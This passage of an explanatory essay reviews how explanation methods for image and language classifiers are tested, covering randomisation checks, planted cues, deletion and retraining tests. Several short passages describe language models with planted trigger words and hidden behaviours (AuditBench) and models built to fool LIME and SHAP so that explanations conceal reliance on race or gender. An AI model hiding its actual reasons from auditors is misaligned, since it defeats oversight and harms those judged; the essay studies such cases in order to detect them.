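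One is that noise counts as success. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM, which is the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues' own comparison with noise gave values near zero for the same reason. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps may get credit for being noisy as well as for depending on the weights.

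Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much noise in the maps matters by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input, which removes much of it. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore seems to explain a small part of the difference between methods.

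The order of randomisation is also a problem. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still pick out the same features. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Features that activate the lower layers strongly also tend to dominate the later layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are ten times as large. If the strong signals increase the unit's output, Binder and colleagues' theorem puts the chance that the weak ones increase it by more at about 3%.

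Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore have stayed much the same too.

The order in which layers are randomised matters less once every layer is random. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same at that point. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether an explanation responds to randomisation, not to rank the methods that do.

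Used in this way, however, the test excludes very little. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tried, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the weights did. They proposed a graded alternative that avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel:

score = (complexity after full randomisation − complexity before) ÷ complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A random network's output is less informative, so its maps should be more disordered and the result should be positive. This measure ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order, and no method came first on every task. A control that assigned scores at random should have come last each time, but a few real methods sometimes ranked slightly below it. Hedström and colleagues measured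 the reliability of the original test and their two variants at about 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Preparing the maps for comparison can also change the result, and the clearest example is dropping the signs of the attributions. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, which showed that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs.

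### What a pass rules out

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests are necessary because an explanation that stays the same when the model's behaviour changes can't be reflecting that behaviour. But randomising the weights sometimes leaves the behaviour on a particular image almost unchanged, so a map that stays the same for one image proves little. If a method's maps stay the same across many images and tasks, the method is not explaining the model.

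An explanation can pass a randomisation test without explaining the model. For example, a program that used the weights to decide how to shuffle a heatmap's pixels would pass because its map would change completely after every randomisation, but none of the maps would show what the model relies on. A trained network also differs so much from a randomised one that a method can tell them apart without being able to show whether the trained network relies on the bird or the feeder in a photo.

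### Recent tests on transformers

Researchers now run these tests on vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and combine information from all of them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers of a small transformer, from the top block downwards, destroyed the explanation maps.

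The procedure still varies between papers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers and leaves out SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

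The result of a randomisation test can depend on the measure used to compare the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the SplitLRP method on VGG16, an older convolutional network, by randomising its last three layers. The maps hardly changed according to rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG (about 0.99), but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a vision transformer that produces its own map of important patches. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the top tenth of patches in each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

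Cosine is unreliable here because the map is smooth and has no negative scores. If two patches score 0.9 and 1.1 in one map and 1.1 and 0.9 in the other, their order is reversed, yet the cosine between the maps is 0.98. Integrated Gradients changed the most by this measure, with a cosine of 0.628. RISE, which uses randomly masked copies of the input, kept a cosine close to 1, although its ranking of the patches also deteriorated. The paper is cautious about RISE's good results in tests that alter the input because its cosine stayed high after randomisation.

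## Tests on models whose reasons are known

Randomisation tests can't show whether a heatmap would reveal that a classifier relies on the feeder instead of the hummingbird. Testing this requires a classifier that is known to rely on a cue like the feeder. Researchers usually make one by planting a cue in the training data, such as a watermark that appears in every photograph of one class and in no others. They train a network on the altered data, confirm that it uses the cue, and check whether the explanation points to it.

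### Making sure the model uses the cue

Planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly from the background alone. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. An attribution map that marked the dog might therefore be faithful, but a test that accepts only the background would count it as wrong.

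Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reassigning labels before they plant the cue. In a two-class task, if each label keeps its original value with probability r and flips otherwise, a classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the original photograph carries no information about the new label, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

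Suppose one class of photographs has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge, and it would then classify half the photographs by the absence of a watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution scores in either place.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted code words in texts, and these words determined the label. They required the model to label almost every text containing the code words correctly, and its accuracy was at least 99.7%. They also required a second model, trained on the original texts, to do no better than chance on the texts with code words, and its accuracy was 50%.

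Even perfect accuracy may not show which parts of a cue a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy by using the objects at the edge and ignoring the rest. They then set a network's weights by hand instead of training it.

### Backgrounds, tags and blur

In the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, most maps marked the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that gave the whole score to the background, and 13 of the 15 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70. Random maps score almost zero. They also compared the maps with a second target, based on the map that the same method gave for the background without an animal, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

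But the second target is easy to match. An edge detector would do well, since adding a dog doesn't change the edges of the bamboo. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82, close to the gradient's 0.83, although its maps had hardly changed in the randomisation tests. The maps were also little use for finding wrong labels. When the team flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image closely resembled the map from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

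A harder test compares a model that uses the cue with one that ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the artefact. They required more than 85% of images to switch for a model that used the artefact and less than 10% for a normal model.

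These are some of their SSIM scores for the tag. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Task and method | Model that uses the tag, compared with the ideal map | Normal model, compared with the ideal map | The two models compared on untagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
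| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The second column of scores undermines most of the apparent success in the first. For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal map better when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because a tag can shift a normal model's score slightly without changing the label, and a faithful map would mark it. The developer still couldn't tell a slight effect from a dangerous one. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some methods tend to give too much importance to features that matter little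 to the model.

The last column concerns a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this developer would get no warning from the maps. The gradient's scores of 0.37 and 0.42 are low enough to show that the two models' maps differed, but a developer normally has no clean model for comparison, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the blur was present and the researchers knew about it.

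Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on the type of cue. They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with random labels and one of five planted changes: a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, a shift in hue or a change in brightness. In the 70 networks that passed 95% accuracy, a faithful map should have put nearly all its score in the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there, but random scores would have put 40% there because the region covered that much of the photograph on average. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, but developers most need help with faint artefacts.

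They then raised r, so that the photograph itself became partly informative, and worked out how much credit the cue deserved. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue alone and at most r with the rest of the photograph alone. The cue therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

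cue's share of the credit ≥ 1.5 − r

With r = 0.8, for example, the cue should receive at least 70% of the attribution, but many maps gave it less. Even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, showed the expected decline only for watermarks.

### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

The 2022 study also tested two methods that don't produce heatmaps. One was TCAV, in which the user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly the score for a class responds to that concept inside the network. TCAV revealed the reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on blur. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, the results for a model that used an artefact were statistically indistinguishable from those for a normal model.

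The other method used influence functions to rank training images. When the test image contained the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on it. This worked for all three artefacts, including the blur, but only because the researchers knew which test images to choose and what to look for in the results.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible artefacts and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

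| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Model using an artefact, no warning | Model using an artefact, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the heatmaps and TCAV made participants slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough for them to reject it. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating as much as the faulty model's. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

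All three kinds of explanation depend on a choice the user makes beforehand. A heatmap can show the tag only if the user picks a tagged image, and TCAV can test for tags only if the user thinks of tags as a concept. Someone who expects a bone-age model to look at bones has little reason to do either. The tools are therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. But a user who already suspects the tag has a good alternative, which is to paste it onto other X-rays and count how many labels change. The researchers originally verified their models this way.

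An earlier experiment with 54 people, part of the 2020 study, gave a somewhat better result for a large, visible cue. Participants rated dog-breed models on the same scale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most of those who saw the faulty model said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. A model that relies on a spurious feature often predicts correctly, so users often don't have wrong predictions to alert them.

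### Settings that decide the result

Some attribution methods find a planted cue almost every time under the right conditions. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on nine combinations of dataset and cue. Some cues were single code words, and others were pairs that mattered only together or in a certain order. The researchers checked how many of each method's top-scoring words were code words.

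Scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector was at least 99% accurate for BERT in seven of the nine cases and at least 87% accurate in the other two. For the LSTM, the same method was only about 50% accurate in most cases. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM, where it found every single-word cue, than on BERT, where it was between 29% and 59% accurate.

Small changes in the calculation mattered just as much. Averaging the numbers in each gradient list, which let positive and negative values cancel, reduced BERT's results to around 40%. For Integrated Gradients, replacing a baseline of zeros with BERT's marker for a hidden word raised the result from 59% to 99% on long film reviews with a single code word. These differences are large, but small ones mean little because each figure comes from one trained model.

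The hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues shows more exactly why the baseline matters. It looks for a few preset colours and counts the pixels of each to decide which colour is the most common. For each colour, it computes

ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

at every pixel, where I_R is 1 if the pixel's red value matches the colour and 0 otherwise, and likewise for green and blue. The result is 1 only if all three match. The images show coloured patches on a dark grey background, so every pixel in a patch counts towards the answer and no background pixel does.

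Integrated Gradients and occlusion both failed the test with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the grey background. The improvement comes partly from the formula, because Integrated Gradients gives a grey pixel a score of zero when the baseline is the same grey, whatever the network does. The crow's black feathers scored zero for the same reason in the earlier example. Choosing the grey baseline therefore excluded the background pixels in advance. With a real photograph, nobody would know which pixels to exclude unless they already knew what the model ignores.

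Other methods passed in part. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even when neighbouring pixels had the same colour. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that count in favour of the answer, once Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct map to match its coarse grid. Whether LIME passed depended on the program that divided the image into patches. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as proof that a method isn't reliable for all networks of this kind, but don't treat a pass as proof that it is. Their network also differs from anything that training would produce.

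### Following a cue as the model learns it

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation changes as the model changes. In one of their three tests, they continue training an image classifier with images in which a white square is paired with a chosen label, and save copies of the network along the way. As the network learns the square, its probability for the chosen label rises, and the square should take up more of the tenth of the pixels that the explanation scores highest. They grade the explanation by the correlation between these two trends. In one example, the correlation was 0.98 for the gradient and 0.61 for LIME.

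Another test uses only the final network and reveals the square gradually, from 10% to 100%. In one example, the gradient did badly, with a correlation of −0.88, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.95. The last test has no planted feature and compares how much the training loss and the explanation change between saved copies of the network, so it is closer to weight randomisation than to a test with a known reason.

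Averaged over the three tests, Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP were the worst of the ten methods on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. These scores are correlations, so they don't measure how much of the square a map finds. If the top pixels covered 1% of the square at first and 5% at the end, rising exactly with the network's reliance on it, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the map still missed 95% of the square.

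As a practical check, He and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% on the objects alone. Integrated Gradients had an SSIM of only 0.25 with a mask of the background, while a variant that squares and averages the scores for noisy copies reached 0.81. The variant had also done better on the trend tests for this network, which supports using those tests to choose a method. The mask doesn't capture everything the network used. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction matched the new background only about 65% of the time, so the objects must have had some influence.

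### Absent and redundant cues

Zhou and colleagues noticed that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can learn to detect the watermark and predict the other class when it is missing, but a missing feature is hard to show on a heatmap. A map for that other class can therefore give a misleading reason for a correct prediction.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it judged the sentiment of sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differed by a known change, and attributed the model's output to its internal features instead of to words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at locating sentiment they had added and 0.52 at locating sentiment they had removed.

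Redundant cues cause a different problem, the saturation seen in the fraud model with two warning signs. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted secret code words in a language model's decision rule. When a single code word triggered the decision, removing it lowered the probability of the planted answer from about 98% to below 1%, and all four attribution methods ranked it first. When any of three code words was enough and all three were present, only 64% of the three words occlusion ranked highest were code words, and 57% for LIME.

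In the same experiment, when a decoy word from the model's instructions appeared in the text without being active, LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of SHAP still ranked the true trigger first every time. These methods can therefore distinguish a cue the model uses from one that merely looks suspicious, at least when a single word decides the answer.

### Whether planted cues resemble learned ones

Most planted cues are easy for explanation methods to find. A white square or an invented code word appears in one place, predicts the label perfectly and resembles nothing else in the data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, for example, reports on coughs planted in recordings of emotional speech.

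The explanations in this 2025 benchmark located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cough is brief and distinct from speech, which suits a method that scores separate stretches of time. A blur or a speaker's accent affects the whole input, so there is much less to single out by scoring its parts.

Cues that models pick up by themselves are often weaker and mixed with legitimate evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, came closer to such cues by planting actors' names in film reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2 learned these cues even though the names were in only 0.3% of the training set. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the name from the negative reviews. When they made the cue rarer and let each name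 appear in the opposite class 20% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points.

LIME separated the planted names from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method that traces the output of selected attention heads (the parts of the network that combine information from different words) matched LIME and left a wider gap between the two groups' scores. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed that method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names, and they say it may not work for other shortcuts. The test also gave each method the name's position, whereas a developer would have to notice the name among the other words.

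*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests rankings of training examples by planting facts that a language model can't have seen before, so the documents that state them are the only possible source. In one case, a ranking based on the standard training loss put a true source 582nd out of 1,000. The few words that stated the fact had little weight, and averaging over the whole document reduced their influence further. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words made the relevant passage stand out.

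Larger tests plant whole behaviours instead of single cues. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. The agent did best with tools that need only a model's inputs and outputs, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on the training used to plant the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

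A model may not have the behaviour that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. For the other six, an explanation that left out the planted reason might have been right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

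If a method misses a strong cue that decides almost every answer, there is little reason to trust it to find a weak one. But a success holds only for similar cues, models and settings, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* rules out a general guarantee for SHAP or Integrated Gradients on questions about spurious features. These experiments also assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but a developer can build a model whose attributions hide a feature it uses.

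Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining the real model, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the planned method finds it. This is good advice, but the developers have to choose which feature to plant, and a method that finds a watermark may still miss a blur. The check is therefore most useful to developers who already have some idea of what might go wrong.

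## Tests that remove what the explanation names

A test with a planted cue needs a specially trained model, and its result may not carry over to the model being explained. Deletion tests work on that model directly. For example, a tester can paint over a feeder that a heatmap highlights and check whether the "hummingbird" score drops. A large drop supports the heatmap, and an unchanged score counts against it.

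Most such tests remove many parts in turn. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a version for heatmaps that dates from 2017. It divides the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranks them by attribution score and replaces them with random colours, starting from the top. If s is the model's score for the class it predicted, the result is

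deletion score = average over k = 0, 1, …, L of [ s(x) − s(x with the top k squares replaced) ]

A good ranking lowers s early, so the average drop is large. Insertion tests instead start from a blurred photograph and restore the highest-scoring pixels first. In these tests, a good ranking brings s back up quickly.

### Formulas for faithfulness

Deletion scores depend only on the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the size of the attribution scores. It compares the drop that the scores predict with the drop that occurs:

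infidelity = average over changes I of ( φ₁I₁ + … + φ_d I_d − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i, and Iᵢ is the amount the tester subtracts from that feature. Lower infidelity is better. The tester has to choose which changes to try, because the formula doesn't specify them.

That choice can decide the result. Take the fraud model from earlier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both warning signs present. Occlusion gave the two signs scores of (0, 0), while SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave them (0.5, 0.5). There are three ways to remove something:

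| Signs set to zero | Actual drop | Squared error of (0, 0) | Squared error of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the tester removes only one sign at a time, the average error is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for SHAP. If the tester also removes both signs together and weights all three rows equally, the average error is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for SHAP. The two methods tie when one test in five removes both signs. With equal weights, giving each sign a score of one third would lower the average error to 0.11.

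Other measures apply to a rationale, which is a set R of features that the explanation singles out, such as the ten highest-scoring words in a text. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of them in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model is given only the rationale, so it should be low if the rationale is enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so it should be high if the prediction depends on the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged each measure over rationales of different lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

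Suppose the rationale for the fraud score includes only x₁. Keeping x₁ alone leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. Deleting x₁ also leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. If the model instead required both signs, as min(x₁, x₂) does, the same rationale would get the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

### Why the measures disagree

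Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The rationale for each explanation is its two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
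|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The scores in the top row exactly equal the effect of removing each feature alone, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 on their own bring the model's score to only 1 out of 20, because feature 1 raises the score mostly in combination with features 3 and 4. The model isn't unusual, either, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

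Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove this disagreement, because the measures test different statements. A highlighted word could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to support the prediction. A list of scores could be a forecast of how far the output will drop, or only a ranking. Someone has to decide what the explanation means before anyone can check whether it is accurate. Each measure also requires choosing which altered inputs to use, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

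The purpose of the explanation can settle some of this. In the fraud example, the customer's question about one warning sign needs a test that removes only that sign, while the auditor's question about the whole rise from 0 to 1 needs tests that remove both. Shanklin and colleagues consider the notice that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Its purpose favours comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but leaves open how to treat effects that two factors produce together. I think developers have to choose the purpose before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever measure makes the method look best.

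An explanation's accuracy can also depend on which output number it explains. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) tested language models that answer set questions with probabilities instead of text. In some of its planted rules, either of two code words was enough. If one word raises the probability to 0.98 and the other then raises it to 0.998, the second word adds only 0.018 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A version of SHAP that explained log-odds identified the interacting pair in 89% to 100% of such cases, and a version that explained probabilities did so in 57% to 82%. When both words were necessary, the two versions did about equally well.

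### Inputs unlike anything in training

Painting over the feeder removes information, but it also adds a flat patch with sharp edges. The classifier was probably never trained on photographs like that, so some of the drop in score may come from the patch. If covering the feeder lowers the score by 0.4 and covering an equal area of sky lowers it by 0.3, the 0.4 drop is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the feeder.

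Text has the same problem. According to the November paper, deleting a word leaves natural-looking text but shifts the position of every later word, while replacing it with a placeholder keeps the positions but inserts a symbol that wasn't in the pretraining data of text-generating models.

Small changes keep the input realistic but may not be enough to change the output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. The data form four clusters, centred on the points where each feature is 2 or −2. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. A common test adds random noise to the feature that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves. At the point (2, 2), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes the first feature below zero about once in 30,000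 draws, so the test can hardly distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 does so 16% of the time, but many of the altered points fall between the clusters, where there are no real data.

Rawal and colleagues also argue that these tests favour the methods that resemble them. LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs for artificial inputs around the real one. If a test checks how well the scores fit such outputs, a method that minimises the same error on the same inputs must score best. Han and colleagues saw this effect earlier, when the best methods in each of their tests used the same type of change as the test. More worryingly, when Rawal and colleagues included a method that assigns scores at random, the noise-based tests ranked it particularly well.

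### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unnatural inputs by making them familiar. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with an average colour.
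3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new network was trained on images with flat patches, so the patches themselves no longer cause errors. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not replace.

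Most of the common methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods beat random choice, and both combine the scores for many noisy copies of the image. One of them squares the scores before averaging, like the variant that did well on He and colleagues' aeroplanes and cats. The experiment also showed that photographs contain a lot of repetition. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still labelled about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for a network trained on whole images.

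Retraining is also ROAR's main weakness. Suppose the original classifier relies entirely on the feeder, and the heatmap correctly marks it. Once the feeders are removed, the new network learns to recognise the bird instead, and its accuracy hardly falls. ROAR would score the heatmap poorly even though it was right about the original classifier. The test measures how much information about the label the marked pixels add to the rest of the image, not what the original network used.

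The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If a heatmap follows the outline of the bird, so does the flat patch that replaces it, and the new network can learn to predict the label from that outline. A method that finds the bird precisely may then look worse than one that scatters its scores. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every method needs a new network for every fraction of pixels removed.

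### Using only real records

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs without retraining. Their measure, AXE, takes the few features that the explanation scores highest and finds the real records most similar to the input on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the input, and the explanation does well if the prediction is right. In the example with four clusters, neighbours chosen by the first feature nearly all have the same output as the input, so AXE is close to 1. Neighbours chosen by the second feature have an even mixture of outputs, so AXE is close to 0.5.

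AXE was used to score four conflicting explanations of a diabetes prediction, with four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each neighbour accounts for 0.2 of the score, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one patient.

A larger test used models built to hide which feature they rely on. These models base their decisions on race or gender, but they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates and use a harmless feature for those, so the explanation names the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that named the true feature with explanations that named the harmless ones, in ten combinations of dataset, attack and number of harmless features. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten. Adding noise to the top feature gave the right answer in seven, and adding noise to the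 other features did so in three. The count of seven overstates how well the first noise test works, because in two of those cases it scored unrelated features more than ten times higher than the true one.

But this was an easy case for AXE. A single feature decided every output, so records that matched on that feature nearly always had the same output. AXE has more trouble when features are correlated. For example, a loan model might use income and ignore postcode, but people in the same postcode might have similar incomes. Neighbours with the same postcode will then tend to get the same decision, and an explanation that names postcode could score nearly as well as one that names income. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. In the hummingbird photographs, an explanation that names the feeder could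 score well whether or not the classifier used the feeder.

### Removing the neighbours

The same approach works for nearest-neighbour explanations if the tester removes training cases instead of parts of the input. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, first asked which layer of a network gives the best neighbours. For 1,000 test images, they checked how often the nearest training image's label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the match rate was 0.328 at the first layer, 0.756 after the three main blocks and 0.881 at the last layer. On handwritten digits, it rose from 0.962 at the first layer to 0.998.

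Part of the rise on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising, because the last layer holds the class scores that determine the network's prediction, and two images with similar scores should usually get the same label.

To test whether the neighbours had helped cause the prediction, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the nearest neighbours of a test image from the training set, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether its prediction changed. They did this for 500 test images, and compared the results with those for the training images that influence functions ranked highest:

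| Training images removed | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influence functions | Digits, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% changed | 23% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 23.4% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 21% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed a fifth of the predictions, and removing 20 changed no more. It is hard to believe that removing one of 50,000 training images would change so many predictions while removing another 19 would add nothing. A simpler explanation is that retraining a network changes some of its predictions even when the training set stays the same. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they removed random images, or none at all, so we can't tell how many of the changes come from the missing neighbours.

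Their other results suggest the same. If the neighbours had supported the correct label, removing them should have raised the loss on the test image. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell on average and rose for only about 30% of the images. Removing the images chosen by influence functions, which should find more important ones, changed about as many predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri attribute this to searching only 1,000 training images for influential ones, which they did to save computing time. That may be part of the reason, but the same pattern would appear if removing either method's images had no effect beyond that of retraining.

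A proper control still wouldn't solve the problem of redundancy. If the network learns the same thing from each of a thousand photographs of frogs, removing 20 of them changes nothing, just as removing one warning sign leaves the fraud score at 1. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images may hold enough information.

### Which training text moves a language model

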